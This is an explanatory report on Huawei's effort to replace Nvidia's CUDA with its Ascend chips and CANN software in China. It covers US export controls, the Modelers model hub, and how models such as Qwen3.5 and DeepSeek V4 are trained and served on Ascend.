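# Modelers (魔乐社区) and Huawei's effort to replace Nvidia's AI chips and software in China

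## Why does Huawei need its own AI software?

Modelers (魔乐社区) is a Chinese model hub, a website where developers publish, find and download AI models, datasets and demo apps. Tianyi Cloud, the cloud business of the state-owned carrier China Telecom, launched it with the electronics company Huawei, and the two built it around Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips. Modelers matters because developers first wrote most AI software for chips from the American company Nvidia, and US export controls have made those chips hard for Chinese developers to get.

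### The US restrictions, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, barring American companies from selling to it without a government license. In 2020 the United States extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best processors.

Controls on China as a whole followed in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. BIS has widened the limits since then, though "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The changes could be abrupt. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales to China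 of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits, then reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

A larger opening came with the H200, a much stronger chip that companies use both to train and to run AI models. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing such exports by default and began to judge each application separately. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States.

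Far fewer chips arrived in China than Washington approved, at least at first. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Those approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes reports that the BIS tables list them as "Approved, not shipped." AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 so far.

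By then Beijing was holding chips back as well. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries, but that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China. In November, Reuters reported in an article carried by AsiaOne that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

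Two days later, a new American rule took effect. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around the controls through "remote computing arrangements". As Morrison Foerster explain, exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the next administration had declined to enforce.

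In early December 2026, the most advanced American AI chips remain off limits to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) confirms. Nvidia can legally sell the H200 to China with a license, but has stopped sending it. Smuggling fills some of the gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A Chinese company may still own many Nvidia chips, but it cannot plan on getting more.

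### How CUDA ties software to Nvidia

Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Anyone can download CUDA for free, and none of these rules is aimed mainly at it. But a company that loses access to the chips can no longer use the code it wrote for them, and must replace both.

Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves. Most write in Python with PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building and training AI models, which engineers at Meta originally developed. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch relies on CUDA to run operations such as matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in a language model.

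In PyTorch the developer writes a single line, `torch.matmul(a, b)`. On an Nvidia machine the following happens:

1. PyTorch checks where the two matrices are stored. Finding them in the memory of an Nvidia GPU, it looks up its Nvidia version of matrix multiplication.
2. That version calls cuBLAS, a CUDA library for linear algebra.
3. The library picks a kernel, a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on one kind of chip. Nvidia's engineers have written many kernels for matrix multiplication alone, because the fastest method depends on the size of the matrices, the number format and the model of GPU.
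4. The GPU runs the kernel on thousands of threads at once, each working on a small part of the answer.

Ascend chips are what Huawei calls neural processing units (NPUs), not GPUs, and they have separate circuits for multiplying matrices and for simpler arithmetic on long rows of numbers. The developer's line of Python can stay the same, but everything below it changes. PyTorch has no built-in support for Ascend, so the developer first loads Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, which uses an interface that PyTorch provides for outside chip makers. When the matrices are in an NPU's memory, PyTorch passes the operation to torch_npu, which calls CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. CANN then supplies a kernel for that particular Ascend chip.

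| Layer | On Nvidia | On Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Link to the chip maker's software | Part of PyTorch | torch_npu, a separate adapter |
| Library of operations | CUDA libraries such as cuBLAS | CANN |
| Kernel | Written for Nvidia GPUs | Written for Ascend NPUs |
| Chip | GPU | NPU |

Every chip maker supports matrix multiplication well, but PyTorch has well over a thousand operations, and a new model may use an unusual one. If CANN has no kernel for that operation, the program either stops with an error or runs that step on the machine's CPU. Using the CPU can be more annoying than an error, because the program appears to work but spends much of its time copying data between the CPU and the AI chip.

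Code that bypasses PyTorch is harder to move. Developers of large models often write their own CUDA kernels for the steps that take the most computation, and these will not run on an NPU, so someone has to rewrite them. According to *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, McMahon's 2025 essay on Huawei's software as a whole, developers who leave CUDA give up large parts of their code, finely tuned libraries, and a big community of people who have already run into the same bugs.

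New versions of PyTorch can also break torch_npu without anyone noticing at the time. PyTorch's developers test new features on Nvidia's chips first, and they do not automatically test each change against adapters that other companies maintain separately. A Huawei engineer acknowledged this weakness at a PyTorch meeting in Shanghai in 2024, according to McMahon.

The program may also run correctly but give slightly different numbers. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 rounds back to 2,048, and so does adding another 1. If the two 1s are added together first, the answer is 2,050. Two kernels for the same operation may add numbers in different orders, and neither is wrong. Number formats can differ as well. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) describes the company's own 8-bit format, HiFloat8, in which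 the split of bits between range and precision varies from number to number. Such differences are usually harmless, but in a language model a tiny change can alter which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and that word affects the rest of the text. A developer who moves a model to Ascend therefore has to test its answers again, even if the program runs without errors.

All of this would matter less if many people already used Ascend, since they would find the faults and publish fixes. But users avoid a chip that little software supports, which leaves software authors with little reason to support it. Nvidia faced the same problem when it released CUDA in 2007, but millions of people had already bought its graphics cards to play games. Researchers could try CUDA on hardware they owned, and Nvidia sent its own staff to help them convert their programs. In 2012 AlexNet, the image-recognition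 system that set off the deep learning boom, was trained on Nvidia's chips with CUDA.

Huawei had no such stock of chips in people's homes, but its customers had fewer and fewer alternatives. It has copied the other half of Nvidia's method by sending engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help rewrite CUDA code, according to Financial Times reporting that McMahon cites. This helps large companies, but it did little for an intern who wrote in February 2025 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, that working with an Ascend 910B was "a road full of pitfalls". The intern could seldom find solutions online and sometimes needed Huawei's engineers to solve a problem.

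### Huawei's three responses

Huawei first responded by building a complete set of its own software. It has been developing CANN since at least 2019, the year of the Entity List decision. MindSpore, its framework for building and training models, runs on top of CANN and does the same job as PyTorch. A developer who uses both depends on no American software at these levels, and Huawei can design each to suit the other. But the developer has to learn a new framework, and most published models come as PyTorch code, which someone has to translate before MindSpore is of much use.

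The second response was to bring Ascend to the tools that developers already use, most importantly through the torch_npu adapter. Huawei also joined the PyTorch Foundation, which governs the framework, as a premier member in October 2023. McMahon notes that this gives Huawei a seat on the governing board, and that the existing premier members, including Nvidia, approved its membership unanimously. However, a board seat does not by itself move torch_npu into PyTorch's main code, where regular testing would help most.

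Huawei supports several other tools in the same way:

- ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a standard file format for trained models. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips, save it in this format and run it on Ascend. McMahon compares it to a PDF, which opens on any computer whatever program produced it. The comparison is a little generous, since some PyTorch operations do not convert cleanly and need rewriting.
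- vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models, that is, for answering many users' requests at once. A plugin called vLLM Ascend lets it run on Huawei's chips.
- Triton is a language for writing kernels in a style close to Python. Its compiler works out many of the details of the chip, so a programmer can write a kernel once and adapt it to different hardware with less effort than a full rewrite.

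These adapters require much less work from developers than MindSpore does. But Huawei has to keep up with other people's projects, because every major change in PyTorch or vLLM can require new work on the Ascend side.

Huawei's third response is to change the chip itself. Programmers of earlier Ascend chips mainly used a style called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). They load a block of numbers into the chip's local memory, apply one instruction to the whole block and write the result back. CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer describes what a single thread does with its own small piece of data, and the chip runs thousands of such threads together. SIMT is often easier for irregular work, such as looking up entries scattered across a large table, where the numbers do not fall into neat blocks. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next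 generation of chips, the Ascend 950, would support both styles. Huawei's cloud business began renting the Ascend 950 to customers outside China on November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

An experienced CUDA programmer should find the Ascend 950 more familiar than its predecessors, but the chip still does not run CUDA programs. The programmer can keep a kernel's overall design but has to replace the calls to Nvidia's libraries and retune it for the chip's different memory and circuits.

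### Opening CANN to outsiders

For years outsiders could do little about faults in CANN, because Huawei kept control of the code. One Zhihu user complained in June 2024 that Huawei had to optimize any public model before it would run on the company's platform, and that this was slow. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, so that anyone could read, correct and add to the code. Nvidia has never done this with CUDA, and hardly needs to, because so many developers already depend on it.

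At Huawei's annual conference that September, Zhang Dixuan, who runs the Ascend business, announced a technical steering committee for CANN and a timetable for publishing the software. Huawei planned to publish all of CANN's operators, its ready-made implementations of mathematical operations, by the end of the month. In December it would add other core parts, including Ascend C, the language programmers use to write kernels for the chips, and MindIE, Huawei's software for running finished models. Zhang also promised outside developers 30,000 development boards and an allotment of computing power each year.

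A year later, on September 30, 2026, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, gave the clearest sign that outsiders could build on CANN by publishing Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. They include DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication; FlashMLA, for the attention step, in which a language model relates each word to the others; and support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). The tools run on top of CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools to reduce reliance*).

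Shan and Patel explain the release as a trade between Huawei, which has chips but no leading AI lab of its own to prove them on, and DeepSeek, which has models but cannot buy the computing power it needs. This partly resolves the standoff between users and software authors, since DeepSeek is both. But DeepSeek's tools suit its own models best. A kernel tuned for its kind of attention, for example, may be of little use to someone whose model has a different design.

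Even with these tools, someone has to adapt each model to Ascend. To run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that was released for Nvidia chips, a developer must find versions of PyTorch, torch_npu and CANN that work together, replace any operation that CANN lacks, convert the number format if necessary, and check the model's speed and answers. Tencent can assign a team to this and call in Huawei's engineers, but a university group or a small company usually cannot, and it makes little sense for many such groups to repeat the same conversion. Huawei and Tianyi Cloud set up Modelers to supply copies of models already converted and tested on Ascend, with the settings that worked, along with openMind, a set of software tools for downloading, training and running them.

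## What does Modelers do for developers who use Ascend chips?

Modelers was running by September 12, 2024, when Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) described it in an account of an industry event. Its launch date is unclear but was probably recent, because two weeks later the head of the site described much of it as still in the planning stage.

At an open-source conference in Beijing, Li Baolong, a product specialist at Tianyi Cloud, said that Chinese AI developers had too few resources in their own language, tools that were hard to learn, and trouble turning their work into a business (Tianyi Cloud, 2024). He said Modelers would collect good Chinese-language resources, offer easy tools for every stage of development, and help its partners reach paying customers. Li talked about bringing China's AI industry together, but Nvidia, CUDA and export controls do not appear in Tianyi Cloud's account. The connection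 with Huawei's chips is clearer from what Modelers published, since it was the first to offer an Ascend version of Open-Sora, a model that generates video.

In a February 2026 post, Modelers (魔乐社区) calls itself a neutral, public-interest community run by a council, but does not name the council's members. One of Modelers' founders makes Ascend chips and the other sells cloud computing, so "neutral" probably means little more than that anyone may publish there.

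### Models, datasets, online chips and contests

The core of the site is its model library. Anyone who registers can publish a model for free and add pictures, videos or a demo that visitors can run online. For datasets, Modelers partnered with OpenDataLab, a Chinese dataset platform. Tianyi Cloud said in 2024 that Modelers planned to support more than 7,000 datasets.

Few students own an Ascend chip, so the online spaces may be the most useful part of the site for beginners. Tianyi Cloud's *大模型推理适配实战* (May 2026) shows how to use one from start to finish. The developer chooses a space with an NPU and a ready-made image, a package with CANN, torch_npu, vLLM and vLLM Ascend already installed. The space opens a command line in the browser and runs on an Ascend 910B2 chip. The developer checks that PyTorch can find the chip, downloads a 3-billion-parameter model that can read pictures, and starts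 it with one command. Finally, the developer uploads the working copy to Modelers for others to use.

These spaces are convenient but fragile. The walkthrough tells readers never to update the packages, because the new versions will clash. It tells anyone who has already updated them to delete the space and start again. It also reports a bug with one family of models in LLaMA Factory, a popular tool that it relies on, and suggests starting those models directly in vLLM. The software was also old. The logs from September 2025 show CANN 8.2, while Modelers' instructions for a new model in February 2026 called for CANN 8.5.

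Contests bring in people who might otherwise never try Ascend. Modelers was the platform for the Xirang Cup, a university AI competition that China Telecom and Huawei started in 2024, and supplied entrants with models, data and tools, according to Tianyi Cloud. In early 2026, Modelers offered prizes for articles about getting models to run. Such articles were worth rewarding, since the intern on Zhihu had found little help online a year earlier.

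### openMind and Hugging Face's commands

Many AI developers already know the tools of Hugging Face, the American company that runs the best-known model hub, and openMind closely copies them. On both Modelers and Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change to its files. To publish from a program, a developer first creates an access token, which works like a password and can include permission to write files. Hugging Face's *Sharing* starts with the same step.

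Modelers' *Model Sharing* describes three ways to upload a model:

- The openMind Hub Client, a Python package, uploads a whole folder with the command `upload_folder`. Hugging Face's package has a command of the same name that takes the same main settings.
- Git, the program that most programmers use to track changes in code, also works on both sites. An extension called Git LFS handles files larger than 100 MB, which most files of model weights are.
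- `push_to_hub` uploads a model from openMind's training tool once training ends. The developer supplies the repository's name and a token through the settings `hub_model_id` and `hub_token`, which have the same names in Hugging Face's training tool.

openMind's smaller commands also match Hugging Face's. To download a single file, a Hugging Face user calls `hf_hub_download` and an openMind user calls `om_hub_download`. To download a whole repository, both call `snapshot_download`.

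A developer with a working Hugging Face script can often move it to Modelers by changing the package name, repository and token. This saves little time on a single script, but a company may have hundreds, and its staff do not have to learn a new way of working. The Modelers client also works with MindSpore, Huawei's own framework. MindSpore's *Modelers Contribution Guidelines* includes an example that saves a MindSpore model and uploads it.

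Switching is just as easy in the other direction. Modelers' *Interconnection with Third-party Communities* explains how to point the openMind client at Hugging Face or at three other Chinese hubs: GitCode, Gitee AI and OpenI. A developer can therefore use openMind without storing any models on Modelers. These commands only move files, so they don't help a developer whose model needs a kernel that CANN lacks.

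### Running Qwen3.5-397B on Ascend

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on the eve of the Lunar New Year in February 2026. Before the end of the month, Modelers had posted the original weights, a compressed version, and instructions for running the model with vLLM Ascend.

The model has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), because it sends each token to a few specialized parts called experts. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case the next token needs them.

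The original weights are in BF16, a 16-bit format that takes two bytes per parameter, so the weights alone need 397 billion × 2 bytes = 794 GB. The Ascend chips in these instructions have 64 GB of memory each, so the developer needs at least 13 of them (794 ÷ 64 ≈ 12.4). The compressed version uses a format called w8a8, with 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next). Its weights take one byte per parameter, or 397 GB in total, and need at least 7 chips.

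The detailed steps in Modelers' post are for a smaller model in the family, with 35 billion parameters. For the largest one, the plugin's own guide, vLLM's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, specifies more than twice as many chips as the weights alone would need:

| Version | Weights alone | Fewest 64 GB chips | Chips in vLLM's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 794 GB | 13 | 32 |
| w8a8 (8-bit) | 397 GB | 7 | 16 |
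| w4a8 (4-bit weights) | about 199 GB | 4 | 16 |

Part of the difference comes from how Huawei sells the chips. The servers in the guide have 8 or 16 chips each, and vLLM divides the model's layers evenly among the chips, so the nearest practical numbers to 13 and 7 are 16 and 8.

The memory left over after loading the weights has to hold the activations and the KV cache, which stores the model's work on the text so far so that it doesn't have to be repeated for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. In vLLM's example for a 16-chip server, vLLM is allowed to use 90 percent of the memory, or about 922 GB. The 16-bit weights would leave 128 GB of that, or 8 GB per chip. The 8-bit weights leave about 525 GB, or 33 GB per chip, which the example uses to accept requests of up to 133,000 tokens and process up to 128 requests at once.

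Some experts also get more work than others, so according to vLLM's guide, a server can start normally and then run out of memory once people use it. The guide's numbers are probably practical recommendations rather than strict minimums, because the 4-bit row lists the same number of chips even though the weights are half the size. A developer who follows the guide needs 16 chips even for the compressed model, either in one server or in two servers of 8, and a model hub can't reduce that number.

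The developer also needs software that supports the model, and in February that software was still unfinished. Modelers' post offers two ways to get it. The slow way is to install CANN 8.5.0 and then build vLLM and vLLM Ascend from source. The developer has to use an exact version of both, add a patch to each that its maintainers had not yet merged, and install a specific version of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. Anyone running the model across several servers has to repeat this on each one.

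The quick way is to download and start a Docker image from Modelers that has everything already installed. This image is probably the most valuable thing Modelers contributed. *Qwen3.5 27B A2 Vllm Ascend*, a guide to a smaller model in the family on another hub, GitCode, sends readers to the same Modelers repository to get the image for their server. Modelers also has instructions for SGLang, a rival to vLLM, but according to Tianyi Cloud, the SGLang images come from Quay, an American site for sharing such images.

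### What the developer still has to do

For a popular model like Qwen3.5, Modelers saves a developer the work of finding software versions that fit together, compressing the weights, and guessing at dozens of startup settings. Several jobs remain:

- **Checking accuracy.** Modelers' post links to a testing tool called AISBench and leaves the test to the reader. vLLM's guide reports that the 8-bit version of the 397B model scored 96.74 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It gives no score for the 16-bit version, so a reader cannot tell how much accuracy the compression cost. GSM8K is also too easy to reveal small losses on harder tasks.
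- **Tuning for speed.** Modelers warned that its Qwen3.5 adaptations were for trial use only and that work on their performance was continuing. Some of the optimizations in vLLM's guide help with one pattern of use and hurt with another, so each developer has to measure them.
- **Fixing mistakes in the instructions.** In Modelers' guide to the 35B model, the server listens on port 8010, but the test requests go to port 8000. Someone who copies both commands will get no answer from the model. An experienced developer will notice this quickly, while a student may blame the chip.
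- **Keeping versions in step.** An image works for the model it was built for. When the next model needs a newer CANN, the developer has to find another image or go back to building from source.
- **Writing missing kernels.** A company with its own CUDA kernels still has to rewrite them.

Developers face the same problems again when new models come out. On vLLM's forum, users asked in April 2026 whether the Ascend plugin supported Qwen3.6, in July whether it would support the image features of Google's Gemma 4, and in August about GLM-5.3 Flash. Modelers can distribute an adaptation quickly, but only after engineers at Huawei, at the model's developer or in the vLLM project have made it.

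### Modelers and its Chinese rivals

Modelers' largest Chinese competitor is ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation founded in November 2022. *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (EHangzhou, 2026) reports that ModelScope had more than 140,000 models and 20 million users in January 2026. *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a report written for ModelScope, gives figures of more than 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and 25 million users by April. These figures are promotional, and a registered user may have visited only once. Neither Tianyi Cloud's 2024 introduction to Modelers nor Modelers' 2026 description of itself gives the number of models or users. A hub with large numbers would normally advertise them, so Modelers is probably much smaller.

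ModelScope also has many of the same Ascend models. vLLM's guide to Qwen3.5-397B links to ModelScope, not Modelers, for all five versions of the weights. A shorter vLLM page, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, also links Ascend users to ModelScope. Eco-Tech publishes the 8-bit version on both hubs under the same name. Even Modelers' guide to the 35B model loads the weights from a folder called "modelscope", which suggests that its author downloaded them from ModelScope.

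Modelers has some advantages for an Ascend user. It provides software images and instructions alongside the models, and its online spaces have Ascend chips, while the free computing time that ModelScope advertises is on GPUs. But a developer who already has Ascend servers and only wants the weights has little reason to prefer Modelers.

GitCode and Gitee AI both belong to code-sharing sites. Gitee AI seems to be the least connected to Modelers, since the openMind client can download from it but cannot upload to it. GitCode is a more serious alternative, because Huawei uses it for its own models. Huawei published openPangu 718B, its largest open-weight model, on GitCode, and its model finder for Ascend users also directs them there. The choice of GitCode matters because openPangu is an important project for Huawei. In December 2026 the company was still using openPangu to show off new hardware,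 with the first low-precision training on the Ascend 950, according to NetEase's *openPangu首发昇腾950低精度训练，全面解锁国产算力潜力* (2026).

Some contests for Ascend developers also run on sites other than Modelers. One that opened on December 4, 2026 offers 140,000 yuan in prizes for making an image-generating model run faster on Ascend A3 chips. Entrants have to generate 30 large pictures, show that they still match the prompts, and submit a method that others can reproduce. According to China.com's *开放报名｜昇腾平台模型适配调优挑战赛* (2026), the organizers provide the chips and the model online through AtomGit, and the contest page is on GitCode. Modelers would have been an obvious place to hold the contest, since it has its own Ascend spaces and has held contests before.

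Huawei still uses Modelers. In June 2025 it told users of Open-Sora Plan, a video model from Peking University, to get the weights from Modelers and the training code from Gitee (Ascend, 2025). Huawei appears to choose a site for each project. This makes sense if its main aim is to sell chips, because an adapted model helps Ascend equally on any hub developers visit.

Modelers is therefore useful to Huawei but easy to replace. If it closed, Ascend users would lose some good instructions, software images and free access to chips, but Huawei could move most of these to GitCode or ModelScope. Tianyi Cloud may have more to lose. In 2024 it promised that developers would be able to move applications from Modelers to commercial platforms with one click, and it may hope that some of them will then rent its computing power.

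## Is China less dependent on CUDA, and do model hubs deserve the credit?

China depends on CUDA much less than it once did to serve AI models, and its best labs can now write fast kernels for Ascend. Its dependence seems to have changed least in training, though companies disclose least about that. Modelers and other hubs probably deserve only a small part of the credit, because others do most of the work of getting models to run on Ascend.

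### Training

The broadest survey of the chips used to train models comes from Hugging Face. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) examined about 4,000 of the site's most downloaded models as of early May 2026. Software searched each model's description, its code on GitHub and any linked paper for signs of particular chips. A strong sign, such as the word "CUDA", could be enough on its own, and a language model judged the weaker ones.

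Signs of Nvidia chips appeared in 1,581 of 3,876 models, and at least 40 percent showed no sign of any chip. Among models with some sign of a chip, Nvidia's share is therefore about two-thirds or more. Zhipu was the only notable lab whose training documents mentioned Ascend. DeepSeek has reportedly trained on Ascend too, but its model descriptions and technical reports do not mention it.

The survey probably understates Ascend's share of training in China. It misses models that Chinese companies publish only on Chinese sites or keep private, and a ranking by downloads favors older models. The word "CUDA" may also appear only because the author explains how to run the model on an Nvidia chip. But a company that trained on smuggled Nvidia chips has a good reason not to say so, so the undisclosed 40 percent could include models that depend on either Nvidia or Huawei.

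The clearest case of training without Nvidia is TeleChat3, a family of models from China Telecom. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by engineers from China Telecom and Huawei, describes models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, all trained entirely on Ascend. Much of the work went into keeping the chips busy, for example by letting them exchange data while they compute. On clusters of thousands of chips, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. The team used Ascend 910B chips, MindSpore and 15 trillion tokens of text, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*.

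TeleChat3 proves that Ascend chips can train a large model, but not how well they do it. RCR Wireless points out that China Telecom has not disclosed how often the training failed or how its efficiency compares with training on Nvidia chips. The 105-billion-parameter model also took fairly little compute to train, because it uses only 4.7 billion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or 6 × 4.7 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek trained entirely on Nvidia chips, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about eight times as many operations.

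Huawei counts many more such models. In September 2026 Zhu Zhaosheng, head of strategy and business development for Huawei's computing business, said that developers had pretrained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend, according to the 21st Century Business Herald (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. The count is hard to interpret without the models' names and sizes, since a small research model is much easier to train than a competitor to DeepSeek's. Zhu also called Ascend the only Chinese platform that supports pretraining. This seems to conflict with Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), which reports that Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips.

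DeepSeek may soon provide a harder test. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Huawei's chips had helped refine one of DeepSeek's models after pretraining, but that Chinese chips were still struggling with training as a whole. In December, *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) cited several sources who said DeepSeek would train its next major model on Huawei's next generation of Ascend chips.

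### Serving

Serving a model is easier to move off Nvidia than training one, because a company can test a finished model on a few machines and go back if something breaks. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, partly with Ascend in mind, and Huawei showed it running on Ascend from the first day. But outside developers had an easier time on Nvidia. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang worked on Nvidia's chips almost immediately, even with the model spread across several servers, and calls this "a great example of the CUDA moat at work".

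Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, did badly in the same tests. Nvidia's engineers had hard-coded one dimension of the model as 4,096 in a kernel, but the larger version of V4 needed 7,168. They then removed the error message without correcting the kernel, so for more than a week the program could produce nonsense without crashing. Nvidia's advantage here therefore came largely from the outside developers who build vLLM and SGLang for its chips first.

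The American chip maker AMD had a worse start. Its MI355X chip at first generated only one or two tokens per second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing slow fallback code with proper kernels. Huawei could presumably make similar gains on models that its engineers spend enough time on.

DeepSeek has since published much better evidence about Ascend. In October it released DeepInfer, the program behind its own services, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On December 1 it added the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, along with figures from two hours of live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The system has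 128 Ascend 950DT cards. DeepSeek did not name the rival it used for comparison, but 赵 thinks it is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since DeepInfer supports that generation of chips. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives the figures for both:

| Per card, except the wait | Ascend 950DT | Rival | Ascend compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput reading prompts (prefill) | 26.03K | 77.74K | 33% |
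| Throughput writing answers (decode) | 7.41K | 17.84K | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Hourly revenue at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

DeepSeek needs about 2.7 Ascend cards to bring in as much revenue as one rival card. This comparison leaves out costs, so Ascend could still be the better buy if a card costs less than 37 percent as much to own and run as the rival. The traffic was also unusual. An average request had about 98,000 tokens of input, but 97.2 percent of it was already in the cache, which left fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process. A service that receives mostly new text could get quite different results.

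A single user would hardly notice that Ascend is slower than its rival. At low load, Ascend generates 332 tokens per second, 94 percent of the rival's speed, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). The gap grows from 7 percent with 8 users to 64 percent with 256, according to 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. That article puts Ascend's raw computing power at 17.9 percent of the rival's and its measured performance at 36.9 percent, and attributes the difference to software. Memory probably explains some of it too, because a chip generating an answer spends much of its time fetching weights and cached data, which faster arithmetic does not speed up.

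Reuters, as quoted in Zuhair's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, reported that other large Chinese technology companies planned to use the Ascend 950PR more widely than earlier models, and liked its faster responses and better compatibility with CUDA, meaning its more familiar style of programming. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. These companies also had few other chips to choose from.

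### Writing kernels

DeepSeek released six tools for Ascend on September 30. Three were for matrix multiplication, attention and TileLang. The others were DeepEP, which moves data between chips when a model's experts sit on different ones, and two smaller projects, TileKernels and DeepSelect. According to 赵, each matches a tool that DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia. A programmer who knows the Nvidia versions can therefore use them as a guide to working on Ascend.

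The tools are already very efficient. After an update in late November, DeepSeek's attention kernels used 98.5 percent of the chip's computing power when reading prompts and 86.1 percent when writing answers, 赵 reports. DeepEP reached 90 to 95 percent of the hardware's maximum bandwidth on 8 to 32 cards. Yet the attention kernel for reading prompts runs at 425 trillion operations per second on the Ascend 950 and 1,350 trillion on Nvidia's B200. Most of that difference comes from the chip, so better code can recover very little of it. These figures cover only the operations that DeepSeek's own models need most.

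In October, Shan and Patel tested a 950PR themselves. In one experiment, they ran a small program that follows a chain of memory addresses, each holding the location of the next, so the chip cannot fetch data ahead of time. The measured delay stayed near 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the program, rose to 182 with 56, and jumped to 391 with 64. That fits a chip with 56 vector cores, the circuits that handle simpler arithmetic, because the last eight copies have to wait for a second turn. Kernel programmers need to know this because a job split into 64 pieces could take about twice as long as the same job split into 56.

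The best number of pieces may differ between variants of the Ascend 950, so a kernel tuned for one may need more work on another. Shan and Patel found many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, though some may exist only for testing.

### Has Ascend passed a turning point?

Zhu also said in September that Ascend's ecosystem had passed the turning point. If so, users and software authors should now attract each other with little further effort from Huawei, as they do with CUDA.

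Huawei's developer figures vary widely. In February, Li Yongle, who runs Huawei's open-source computing business, said Ascend had 4 million developers, according to GMT8Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). Zhu said that CANN's open-source community had just over 5,200 monthly active users, or about one for every 770 of those developers.

The 4 million figure probably includes everyone who has ever registered, even students who took one course and never came back, so it shows how many people Huawei has reached. The 5,200 figure is a better guide to how many people take part in CANN's development, but it can leave out people who run PyTorch on Ascend every day and never visit the community. The number of regular Ascend developers is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two.

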